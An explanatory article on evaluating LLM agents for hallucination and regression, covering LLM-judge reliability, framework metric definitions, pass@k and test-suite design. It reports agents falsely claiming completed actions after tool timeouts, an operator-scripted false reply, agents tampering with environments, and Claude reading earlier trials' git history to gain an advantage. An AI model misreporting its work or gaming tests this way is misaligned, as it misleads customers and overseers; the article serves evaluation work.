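# Automated evaluation of LLM agents for hallucination and regressions, and the reliability of LLM judges

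## Agents, hallucination, regression and graders

Automated evaluation of LLM agents means running software built on large language models (LLMs) through prepared test cases and scoring the results with other software. An LLM is a neural network that produces text in response to text. An agent is an LLM together with the software that lets it call tools, such as a database search or a payment service, and act over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, look things up and answer customers. Developers test in particular for hallucination, in which an agent states or does something that its evidence does not support, and regression, in which an agent gets worse at a task after part of the system changes. Another LLM, called the LLM judge, does much of the scoring, so its mistakes affect the scores.

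### How an agent works

A language model only returns text. The program around it, called the agent harness, carries out the actions it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a message and control goes back to the user.

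Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a system an "agent" only if the model chooses its own next step, and a "workflow" if a programmer fixed the steps in advance. Customer support is one of its two main examples of a good use for agents, partly because software can issue a refund or update a ticket.

The model has access to the world only through the text that the harness passes to it. When a tool fails, the harness adds the error message to the prompt, but nothing in the loop forces the model's next message to be consistent with that error.

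Four terms for testing such a system come from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is one test case, with its inputs and success criteria. A trial is one attempt at a task. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including messages, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

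### A refund that never happened

An agent's reply can differ widely from the actual outcome, as this invented example shows. On 14 April, a customer asks an online shop for a refund on a pair of headphones. The agent's instructions say that the shop allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. The agent calls the order-lookup tool, which returns a purchase date of 3 March and a total of $84. It then calls the refund tool, but the payment service times out, and the harness records the timeout. The agent makes no further calls. Its reply confirms the order of 3 March for $84 and tells the customer that the shop has issued the refund under its 60-day policy, but the payments database has no record of a refund.

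| Claim in the reply | Evidence in the transcript | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The order dates from 3 March | Order lookup: 3 March | Yes |
| The order came to $84 | Order lookup: $84 | Yes |
| The shop has issued the refund | Refund tool: timeout | No |
| The refund window is 60 days | Policy in the instructions: 30 days | No |

The customer has little reason to doubt the reply. The date and amount match the receipt, and the purchase is 42 days old, so the invented 60-day policy makes the invented refund look proper. A shop with a real 60-day policy and a working payment service could send the same reply, so a grader who reads only the reply can't tell whether the policy and refund are real.

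Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured this limitation on a simulated support desk by inserting single faults into correct runs. Four of the six fault types, including a refund without the required eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged. An LLM judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of those faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often, so these rates don't show that it could detect the faults.

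Agents do produce transcripts like the invented one. In a case from *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent transcripts with injected risks, the mail server times out and the agent reports that the email went to all participants. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this pattern false success and counts it in 9,876 customer-service transcripts from tau2-bench, a benchmark that compares the final state of the environment with the state the task required. Agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those failures (about 36%) the closing message asserted a completed action. The share was 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani labeled the closing messages by word patterns, and these labels matched manual ones in 91.5% of the 200 cases Advani checked.

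### What counts as a hallucination

The refund reply contains one hallucination or two, depending on what the grader compares it with. Factual consistency, also called faithfulness or groundedness, means that the source supports every claim in an output. The source is whatever material the output had to respect, such as retrieved passages, tool results, a policy or instructions. Factuality means that a claim is true, whether or not the source supports it.

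A timeout shows the difference between the two, because it does not prove that the refund failed. *RECEIPT* (2026), a study of tool calls that do not return as expected, distinguishes what a process does, what the harness records and what the agent reports. If the payment service had moved the money and only its confirmation had gone missing, the agent's sentence about the refund would be true, but nothing the agent had received would support it. Conversely, if the shop had cut its window to 14 days and nobody had updated the instructions, a reply that quoted 30 days would be consistent with its source but false.

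Researchers disagree about which of these failures to call hallucinations. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination as inconsistency with the input or the training data, and treat factuality separately. In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. They don't count this as a hallucination because the answer, though out of date, is consistent with the training data. In another, a document places the 2024 Games on Mars, the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. They count this as a hallucination because the answer, though true, contradicts the document.

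Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, want every evaluation to state its assumptions. They argue that each definition assumes a reference world that determines what is true, a view of that world that the model receives, and a rule for conflicts between sources. A claim can then be true, false or unknown, and only false claims are hallucinations. In the refund example, if the transcript is the only reference, the 60-day window is false and the refund is unknown after a timeout, so there is one hallucination. If the payments database is added, both claims are false and there are two. Two careful teams could therefore report different hallucination rates for the same replies. A broad definition suits agents, covering any claim or action that the source or the facts do not support, but a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing the definition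 used.

The word "action" matters in that definition because the refund call was itself a mistake. The order was 42 days old, and the limit was 30. If the payment had gone through, the shop would have lost $84 against its own rules, even though the agent's reply could have been entirely true if it left out the policy.

Researchers again disagree about how much of this to call hallucination. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that tries to click a "Submit" button on a page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". They count that as hallucination because the action presupposes something false about the page. They class a poor choice based on a correct picture of the environment as a planning error, and disregard of the goal as an instruction-following error. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, use a much broader definition that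 includes "fictitious or erroneous operations" at any stage of an agent's work. The narrower definition is tidier but harder to apply. Under it, the refund call is a hallucination only if the model was wrong about the window when it made the call, and a transcript may not show whether it was.

Sometimes following the source means saying something false. In a support task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the operator instructs the agent not to tell customers that the shop has denied a refund, and to say instead that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there. The benchmark counts this false reply as wrong, but a grader that checked replies only against the instructions would pass it.

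### Regression and drift

A regression occurs when a change to the system makes an agent worse at something it used to do. Drift is broader and includes any change in behaviour over time, for better or worse, often unannounced. Anthropic advises developers to keep regression tasks, which the agent should pass nearly every time, separate from harder tasks that measure what it cannot yet do. Any drop in the regression score is then a warning.

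If the refund agent handled timeouts properly last month and invents refunds today, the cause could lie in any of several places.

| Part | A change that could break the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider updates the model, or the shop fine-tunes it on its own data |
| Prompt | An editor shortens the instructions and buries the 30-day rule |
| Tool | The refund service starts returning an empty result where it used to return an error |
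| Harness | The harness begins to condense long conversations and loses the timeout message |
| Serving | The provider runs the same model at lower numerical precision or on different hardware |

The shop controls only some of these. Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update models under unchanged names, and that training a model for one purpose can alter its behaviour on unrelated questions. Harness changes are easy to overlook because they look like routine infrastructure work. The coding agent that Bolin describes replaces its conversation history with a shorter version once the history passes a size limit, so changing that step alters what the model receives even though the model and the instructions stay the same. Document changes also count, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*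 (2026) calls for rerunning the regression tests after any major update to the document collection or to the method that ranks retrieved passages.

Changes in how a model is served are the hardest to identify from outside. During a small manual trial for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper takes this as a hint of unannounced infrastructure changes, but the evidence is weak because agents vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, list the reasons: model output is not exactly reproducible even at the setting meant to remove randomness, tools read data that has since changed, and retries alter how many times a step runs. Some authors also call this variation drift, and *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language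 models* (2026) uses the term "baseline behavioural drift". To address this, Kaplan borrows the null test from laboratory practice. It compares two samples of the same unchanged system to measure how much difference noise alone produces.

### Three kinds of grader

A grader is the program code, language model or person that assigns the score. For the refund task, a few lines of code could query the payments database for an $84 refund, find none and fail the trial. Code is fast and cheap, and the same check on the same data gives the same verdict every time. But code is poor at checking prose. Mohammadi wrote a checker with eight rules about the order and content of tool calls. It caught every fault of four types but none of the 50 replies that contained an invented promise, because none of the rules checked the reply's text.

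Given the policy, the transcript and a written list of criteria, an LLM judge can detect that "60-day" contradicts "30 days" however the agent phrases it. But it costs more than code, it may return different verdicts on the same transcript, and someone has to check it against human graders. Human graders, especially specialists, set the standard for code and LLM judges, but they are slow and expensive. Anthropic recommends using code where possible, an LLM where code won't work, and people mainly to validate both.

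The main reason to automate grading is the time it takes by hand. Fifty tasks with five trials each produce 250 transcripts. At three minutes per transcript, a person needs twelve and a half hours to grade them, and the team should repeat the evaluation after every change to the prompt, the tools or the model.

### How to measure a judge

To find out how good a judge is, a team has people label a sample of transcripts and compares the judge's verdicts with their labels. Suppose people label 100 replies from the refund agent and find errors in 20 of them:

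| | Judge flags an error | Judge finds no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: error | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Human label: no error | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the judge flags, or 14 / 20 = 0.70. Specificity is the share of error-free replies that it does not flag, or 72 / 80 = 0.90. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, (0.70 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.80. A judge that guesses at random scores 0.5.

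Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the labels, is (14 + 72) / 100 = 0.86. A judge that never flagged anything would still have an accuracy of 0.80 on this sample, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5. The choice of metric can change which judge a team picks. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, of which 8.3% were violations. The judge that caught 57% of the violations had the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the one that caught 76% had the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

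Their argument for balanced accuracy bears directly on regressions. If a share x of replies contains errors, the share that the judge flags is

sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x).

With the judge in the table, a true error rate of 10% is measured as 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 16%, and a true error rate of 20% is measured as 22%. The ten-point rise shrinks to six points because it is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.6, a quantity known as Youden's J. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy preserves the most of any real difference between two versions of an agent.

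This holds only if the judge is equally good on both versions. If a new version makes mistakes that the judge tends to miss, it can get worse without any rise in the score. Balanced accuracy also gives both classes equal weight, so a shop that loses more from a false refund notice than from a needless review may reasonably prefer the more sensitive judge.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance. Its formula is κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. In the table, Po is 0.86. The humans mark an error in 20% of cases and the judge in 22%, so by chance both would mark an error in 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.044 of cases and both would find no error in 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.624. Pe is therefore 0.668, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.58. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with a similar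 gap, where raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59 on the same data.

Kappa depends heavily on how common errors are. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, grades 1,000 replies of which only 20 contain errors, it flags 14 of the 20 and 98 of the 980 good ones, so only one flag in eight now marks a real error. Agreement rises to 0.896, but chance agreement rises to 0.872, so kappa drops to 0.18.

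Particular kinds of agent failure are often rare, which can make published kappa values hard to interpret. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, Gemini-3-Flash as judge reached a kappa of 0.85 with human labels on file-reading violations but −0.01 on tampering with the environment. The paper attributes the below-zero values largely to the scarcity of such violations, so a low kappa here is weak evidence that the judge is bad. High raw agreement on the same items would also be weak evidence that the judge is good, since a judge that flags nothing would achieve it too. On one of the scales in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of information extraction from court rulings, both annotators gave every item the top mark, which left kappa undefined (zero divided by zero).

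## How frameworks define their metrics

A judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on the question it is asked. Developers often take that question from an evaluation framework, a software library that supplies ready-made metrics, prompts for the judge and default pass marks. Two frameworks can define "faithfulness" differently and so give the refund reply different scores, even when they use the same judge and it makes no mistakes.

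### Scoring claim by claim

Ragas is an open-source framework for testing retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages relevant to a question and a model answers from them. Its *Faithfulness* metric is the fraction of claims in a response that the retrieved context supports. A judge splits the response into claims and checks whether each one follows from the context. In the documentation's example, the response contains two claims about Albert Einstein, that he was born in Germany and that he was born on 20 March 1879. The context supports the first but gives his birthday as 14 March 1879, so the score is 0.5.

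The refund reply also scores 0.5, because only the date and the amount are supported. The 60-day window contradicts the instructions, while the refund is only unconfirmed.

Ragas counts neither of the bad claims towards the score, but DeepEval, another open-source framework, counts one of them. Its *Faithfulness* metric uses the same division but treats a claim as truthful if it "does not contradict any facts" in the context, so the unconfirmed refund counts in the agent's favour and the reply scores 0.75. A setting that stops ambiguous claims from counting would bring the score back to 0.5, but it is off by default. The FAQ on the same page as the formula gives the stricter definition, in which only supported claims count, so a developer who read the FAQ but not the formula would misread the score.

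Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations*, a monitoring company's guide to the Ragas metrics, uses another version. It divides the number of contradicting statements by the total number of statements, which reverses the score so that higher is worse.

| Rule | Claims counted | Score for the refund reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas: supported claims | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| DeepEval, default: claims without a contradiction | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
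| DeepEval, ambiguous claims penalised | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Datadog's description of Ragas: contradicting claims | 1 of 4 | 0.25 (lower is better) |

The gap grows when an agent invents things its source never mentions. A reply made up of ten such claims would score 0 in Ragas and 1.0 under DeepEval's default. The looser rule is somewhat useful because it tolerates harmless general knowledge, such as a remark that card refunds take a few days. But it is poor at detecting false success, because the evidence is usually a missing confirmation rather than a contradiction.

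The score also depends on how the judge splits the reply into claims, even if it makes no error about the facts. If the judge keeps "issued the refund under its 60-day policy" as one claim, the Ragas score rises to 2/3. If it separates those two but merges the order's date and amount, the score falls to 1/3.

Both frameworks take retrieved passages as context, but most of the evidence about the refund is in tool results. A developer who supplied only the written policy would leave three of the four claims unsupported. The Ragas score would then be 0, while the DeepEval score would still be 0.75.

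According to *Evaluation Criteria*, a metric in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) checks individual sentences, rather than claims, against the developer's instructions, the user's prompt, the tool definitions, and the tool calls with their results. A judge labels each sentence supported, unsupported, contradictory, disputed or not applicable, and the score is the share of sentences labelled supported or not applicable.

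If the refund reply has one sentence about the order and a false one about the refund, it scores 0.5. If the agent adds three sentences of pleasantries and the judge labels them not applicable, the score rises to 4/5 = 0.8. That is the pass mark in ADK's sample configuration, so the reply could pass with the false refund claim still in it. By default, the metric covers only the final response, so it misses anything false the agent told the customer earlier in the conversation.

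Changing a configuration setting can also change how a metric is defined. DeepEval lets developers replace the LLM judge with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for fixed questions. In the Jev-only mode, the score is a weighted mean of three answers: whether the context supports every claim (weight 2), whether no claim contradicts it (weight 1), and how much of the reply it supports (weight 1). With answers of 0, 0 and 0.5, the same refund reply would score 0.125 instead of 0.75, and would fail instead of pass at DeepEval's default threshold of 0.5.

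### Scoring whole replies

Other evaluators rate the whole response without splitting it into claims. In Microsoft's Groundedness evaluator, a model gives the response a score from 1 to 5, while Groundedness Pro returns only pass or fail. The default pass mark for the first is 3, according to Microsoft's Chinese-language documentation page *Retrieval-Augmented 世代(RAG)評估器*. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a similar five-level scale that compares the latest turn with the conversation history. These scales are cheaper to run, but how much a single false claim lowers the score depends on the judge. On Microsoft's scale, a reply that is half right could plausibly get a 3 and pass.

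DeepEval also has a *Hallucination* metric, which is the fraction of context documents that the reply agrees with, so higher is better. The refund reply contradicts only the policy, so it scores 2/3 if the policy, the order record and the refund tool's error are separate documents, and 0 if the developer pastes all three into one document.

An older version of Confident AI's documentation counted the contradicted documents instead, which gave the refund reply a score of 1/3. A team that upgraded the library and kept its old chart could see its hallucination score double even though the agent hadn't changed.

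Some metrics compare the reply with an answer that a person wrote in advance. One of ADK's metrics uses ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the two texts share. If the reference is "The shop has not issued the refund" and the agent writes "The shop has issued the refund", six of the seven reference words appear in the reply, an overlap of 0.86, even though the missing "not" reverses the meaning. ADK's alternative is a judge that decides whether the two answers mean the same thing, which should catch the difference.

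Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, can also use a judge in this way. *Scorers* describes one grader that checks whether the output contains a fact specified by the task's author. The refund reply fails if that fact is "no refund has gone through", but passes if it is "the order came to $84", whatever else the reply contains.

### Matching tool calls

A grader can ignore the agent's prose and compare its tool calls with a reference list. Under the 30-day rule, the refund agent should have looked up the order and then declined the refund, so the reference list has one call, but the agent made two. ADK has three matching rules for this comparison, and LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* describes four in the company's agentevals package.

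| Rule | Requirement | Refund transcript |
|---|---|---|
| ADK exact, LangChain strict | The same calls in the same order | Fail |
| LangChain unordered | The same calls in any order | Fail |
| LangChain subset | No calls outside the reference list | Fail |
| ADK in-order | All reference calls in order, extras allowed | Pass |
| ADK any-order, LangChain superset | All reference calls, extras allowed | Pass |

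ADK's "any-order" and LangChain's "unordered" sound alike, but only ADK's rule allows extra calls, so they give opposite results for this agent, whose violation is an extra call. The subset rule detects the violation, but it would also pass an agent that called no tools and made up the whole answer.

None of these rules tests whether the reply is true. If the headphones had been 20 days old, the reference list would have included both calls, and the transcript would have passed under every rule despite the timeout and the false confirmation. Even LangChain's strict mode allows message content to differ from the reference.

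Ragas offers partial credit. In Ragas' *Agentic or Tool use*, tool-call accuracy is the share of correct arguments, multiplied by 1 if the calls are in the expected sequence and by 0 if they are not. A softer metric, F1, combines precision (the share of the agent's calls that were expected) with recall (the share of expected calls that the agent made):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

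The refund agent has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67, while its strict accuracy is 0. Accuracy can also be higher than F1. If an agent should refund $84 on an order but refunds $48, one of its two arguments is right, so its accuracy is 0.5. Its F1 is 0 because F1 requires all the arguments of a call to match. The documentation's example of an extra call shows an F1 of 0.67, but the formula gives 0.8, so recomputing a few scores by hand is worthwhile before relying on them.

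Google and Anthropic disagree about how useful matching is. For ADK, Google recommends it in regression testing, to check that an update has not changed the agent's tool calls. Anthropic finds that checking for a fixed sequence makes tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. It generally prefers to grade the result. Anthropic's objection seems strong for regressions. For example, an exact match would report a failure if a new model checked the policy before the order, even if the agent had not got worse. Matching is safer for a few calls that the agent must always or never make, such as an identity check before a payment.

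ADK also reports the number of tool calls, model calls and tokens in every evaluation, but sets no pass mark for them. These counts can show that an agent has started to loop or retry. The model-call and token counts would be deterministic only if the model produced the same output every time, though the documentation calls them deterministic for a given input and model.

### Checking the outcome

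Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the predecessor of tau2-bench, combine an outcome check with a check on what the agent told the customer. Their score is

r = r_action × r_output,

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and know how much money two options would save. The agent passes if the bottle's return is the only change to the database and its messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". It can word the rest as it likes.

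The refund transcript's score depends on the expected database state. A check that looks for an $84 refund fails the trial. But the shop's rules forbid this refund, so the correct database has none, and a check written from the policy gives r_action = 1, even though the agent tried to issue the refund and a timeout stopped it. The reply still fails if the required text is "30 days", but it passes if the required text is only the amount.

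Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 may not mean the agent succeeded. For example, an agent could score 1 after returning an item without getting the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires. The check can also fail an agent that succeeds. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a tau2-bench flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result.

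Ragas's agent goal accuracy metric uses an LLM judge to infer the outcome from the conversation, although its name suggests a direct check of the outcome. The judge has no access to a database, so it may accept an agent's false claim that it completed an action. In the version without a reference, the judge also infers what the user wanted. The customer in the example wanted a refund, so an agent that correctly refused could score 0.

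### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria for the judge. In ADK, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion several times (five in the sample configurations), and the framework takes the majority answer. The score is the average over the criteria. If a judge errs 20% of the time, independently on each repetition, the majority of five answers is wrong about 6% of the time. Voting doesn't help when the judge makes the same error on every repetition, and LLM judges do make such errors.

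Anthropic gives a rubric for a refund task with three criteria: the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its response on the policy it had retrieved. The refund reply could meet the first two and fail the third, for a score of 0.67. If it also met two added criteria for tone and brevity, its score would rise to 0.8, which is ADK's sample pass mark. Averaging can therefore pass a polite reply that makes a false statement about money. A team can avoid this by requiring every criterion to pass, which Anthropic lists as one way to combine graders.

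Anthropic also recommends a separate judge call for each dimension and an explicit "Unknown" option for when the evidence is missing. The failures a rubric can catch still depend on how its criteria are worded. The refund reply passes "The resolution was clearly explained" but fails "The reply confirms a refund only if the refund tool returned a success message." Writing the second criterion requires someone to foresee that failure.

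### Pass@k and pass^k

An agent's results vary between trials, so frameworks combine the results of several trials into one number. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k suits code generation, where unit tests can be used to find a working solution among several attempts. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where the agent has to succeed every time.

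If a team runs n trials of a task and c of them succeed, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The team then averages the estimates over all tasks. With four successes in five trials, there are ten ways to choose three trials, and four of those leave out the failure. Pass^3 is therefore 0.4. Every choice of three includes a success, so pass@3 is 1. Cubing the observed success rate would give 0.8³ = 0.51, and this shortcut is too high on average because upward chance errors in the rate add more to its cube than downward ones remove.

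Averaging first and raising to a power afterwards causes a different error. Anthropic's example is an agent with a 75% success rate per trial, which passes three trials in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. This is correct for a whole suite only if every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent always passes half of the tasks and passes the other half 50% of the time. The average is still 75%, but pass^3 is

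(1³ + 0.5³) / 2 = 0.5625,

or about 56%. If it always passes three quarters of the tasks and never passes the rest, pass^3 is 75%. The average success rate therefore cannot tell a team how consistent its agent is.

The τ-bench results show the same effect. GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail trials. If all tasks had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The measured figure was about 25%, so it must have passed some tasks almost every time.

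Inspect's *Scoring Metrics* includes both estimators among its reducers, the functions that combine the trials of one task. The default reducer is the mean. The choice matters for regression testing, as in this case where an agent passed five of five trials last month and passes three of five now:

| Reducer | Last month | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Most common score | 1 | 1 |
| Pass@3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
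| Pass^3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A team that tracked pass@3 or the most common score would miss the decline. Here too, metrics with the same name can use different formulas. Axiom's *PassAtK()* returns 1 if any trial reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, so k is the number of trials the team ran, and running more trials can only raise the result. With one success in five trials, it returns 1, while the estimator gives 0.6 for pass@3.

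### Turning regression and drift into numbers

The simplest measure of a regression is the difference in pass rate between two versions of an agent on the same tasks. This difference equals the share of newly passing tasks minus the share of newly failing ones, so fixes can hide regressions. If an update fixes eight tasks out of 100 and breaks eight others, the pass rate stays the same. A list of newly failing tasks reveals these regressions, but it is sensitive to noise. A task that the agent passes 90% of the time has a 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% chance of passing in the first run and failing in the second, so about nine out of 100 such tasks would look newly broken even if the agent had not changed. Running each task several times reduces these false alarms.

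Drift needs a measure that does not depend on better or worse. One option is to sort replies into categories and compare the proportions. Suppose the refund agent approved 50% of requests last month, refused 30% and passed 20% to a person, and the figures are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

½ × (|0.50 − 0.40| + |0.30 − 0.30| + |0.20 − 0.30|) = 0.10.

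This distance means that a tenth of the replies would have to change category for the two months to match. Inspect can report the proportions, computed over all trials. The distance does not show whether the agent improved, and it would be zero even if the agent approved the same share of requests but for the wrong customers. A null test shows what distance is normal for an unchanged agent.

To block a release automatically, a team has to set thresholds for these numbers. Frameworks mostly provide thresholds for single test cases, which can hide a decline. At DeepEval's default threshold of 0.5, a reply with two supported and two contradicted claims passes, as does one with four supported claims. An update could therefore introduce errors into every reply without changing the pass rate. DeepEval's strict mode avoids this by accepting only a perfect score.

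The release rule might require a pass rate of at least 95% on the regression suite. This would allow a fall from 99% to 96%, so a team may also want to limit the drop from the previous version and block the release whenever a critical task starts to fail.

The comparison is also valid only if the judge stays the same. ADK's sample configurations name the judge as "gemini-flash-latest", and DeepEval's default Jev model is "jev-latest". If the provider points such a name to a newer model between two runs of the suite, the score can change even if the agent hasn't. Naming a fixed version of the judge, and regrading old transcripts after any change to it, would separate the judge's effect on the score from the agent's.

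### Scoring an agent that declines to answer

After the timeout, the agent could have told the customer that it did not know whether the refund had gone through, but many metrics give no credit for that. When Inspect converts grades to numbers, a correct answer becomes 1, a partly correct one 0.5, and both an incorrect answer and no answer become 0. Its text-matching scorers also mark an empty response as incorrect, though they record the reason. If an agent has a probability p of being right, it earns p on average by guessing and 0 if it doesn't answer, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above 0.

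A penalty for errors can change this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t), where t is a confidence level that the team chooses. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. If there is a 30% chance that the refund went through despite the timeout, then at t = 0.9 confirming it has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6. An agent can only adapt to such a rule if its instructions include the rule, and only as well as it can estimate its own confidence.

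Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose that on 100 questions one version of an agent gets 70 right and 30 wrong, while a more cautious version gets 65 right, 5 wrong and declines 30. The first version is more accurate, so a regression test based on accuracy would report a five-point drop after an update to the second. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the first scores 40 and the second 60. The cautious version scores higher at any penalty above 0.2, which corresponds to a t of about 0.17. Reporting the right, wrong and declined answers separately lets readers apply their own penalty.

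Claim-level faithfulness has the opposite weakness, since a reply can score well by leaving things out. A reply that stated only the date and amount of the order would score 2/2 in Ragas without answering the customer's question. For research agents, Anthropic recommends pairing groundedness checks with coverage checks, which list the key facts a good answer must include. The same pairing would help here, with the refund's status as a required fact.

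If a judge has an "Unknown" option, the team has to decide how to count those answers. If a judge passes 80 replies out of 100, fails 10 and answers "Unknown" on 10, the pass rate is 80% with the unknowns counted as failures and 89% with them left out. Leaving them out overstates the agent's pass rate if the judge answers "Unknown" mostly on bad replies, as it might when a tool has timed out.

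## How test suites are built

These metrics need tasks to run on, and many teams that deploy agents have no fixed set. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use, and 15 had no curated tasks with expected outputs. Those 15 relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions of the agent to different users. Of the other five, one wrote its tasks from scratch with expert labels, and four assembled them from existing test cases, logs and support tickets.

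Only 31 survey respondents said how they evaluate their agents, and they could choose several methods. Of these, 74% had people check the outputs, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules. Pan and colleagues write in the abstract that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but a question that allows several answers can't show which method a team relies on most. The respondents also came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and the researchers advise against treating the figures as estimates of how common each practice is.

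### The first tasks

The time it takes to build a suite is one reason to go without one, since some of the interviewed teams had spent months collecting and labelling data. In its January 2026 guidance, Anthropic recommends starting with only 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, so a few tasks are enough to detect them, while a mature agent needs a larger and harder suite. The tasks can come from the checks developers already do by hand, the bug tracker and the support queue, starting with the failures that hurt users most. The false refund would become a task with the customer's message, a 42-day-old order, a refund tool that times out, and a rule that the reply must not confirm a refund.

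Bug reports cover only the failures that somebody noticed, and a customer who believes a false refund notice may not complain for weeks, so developers add synthetic cases. Red Hat's *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026) includes a sample file with four queries for a support agent: a question about returns, a comparison of two price plans, the word "Hello", and a demand for all customer records. For the last two, the list of expected tool calls is empty. The greeting is there because an update can make an agent run a web search every time someone says hello, even though all the ordinary software tests pass.

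When Anthropic tested web search in Claude.ai, it included both questions that needed a search and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind would have rewarded a model that searched for almost everything. The refund agent likewise needs test orders that it must refund and others that it must refuse. If every order were past the 30-day limit, an agent that never refunded anyone would get full marks.

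Developers can't easily tell when a test suite covers enough. For ordinary software, they can measure how much of the code their tests execute, but Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, find no accepted equivalent for agents. They also cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered requirements such as security, performance and resilience, which include handling a tool that times out.

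### Reference solutions and clean environments

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt. The task description also has to mention everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found that an agent could write a correct script and still fail, because the task didn't say where to save it and the tests checked only one location.

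A reference solution is a known answer that passes every grader. It shows that the task is solvable and the graders work. For the late refund, it would be a transcript in which the agent looks up the order and explains the 30-day limit. It also helps to check that a known bad answer, such as the false confirmation, fails. If a strong model fails a task in all of 100 trials, Anthropic first suspects that the task is faulty.

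Each trial should start from a fresh copy of the environment. If a refund from one trial stays in the database, the next trial begins with an order that the shop has already refunded. Leftover data can also raise scores. In some internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the git history (the record of code changes) from earlier trials. Trials that share resources can fail together. If ten trials fail because the test machine ran out of memory, the failures reflect one fault in the machine and are weak evidence about the agent.

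### Turning capability tasks into regression tests

Many regression tasks begin as harder "capability" tasks. Once the agent passes them reliably, Anthropic moves them to the regression suite, which the team runs continuously. Descript, a video-editing company, keeps separate suites for quality and regressions.

Running a task many times before promoting it is worthwhile, because an agent that passes the task 80% of the time still has a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance of passing five trials in a row. If the team promotes the task after those five passes, the task will set off a false alarm in about one run out of five.

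Moving tasks that agents reliably pass into the regression suite leaves the capability suite short of hard tasks. Qodo, a code-review company, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the short coding tasks Qodo used for testing did not capture the model's gains on longer work. Qodo then built a new set of agent tasks.

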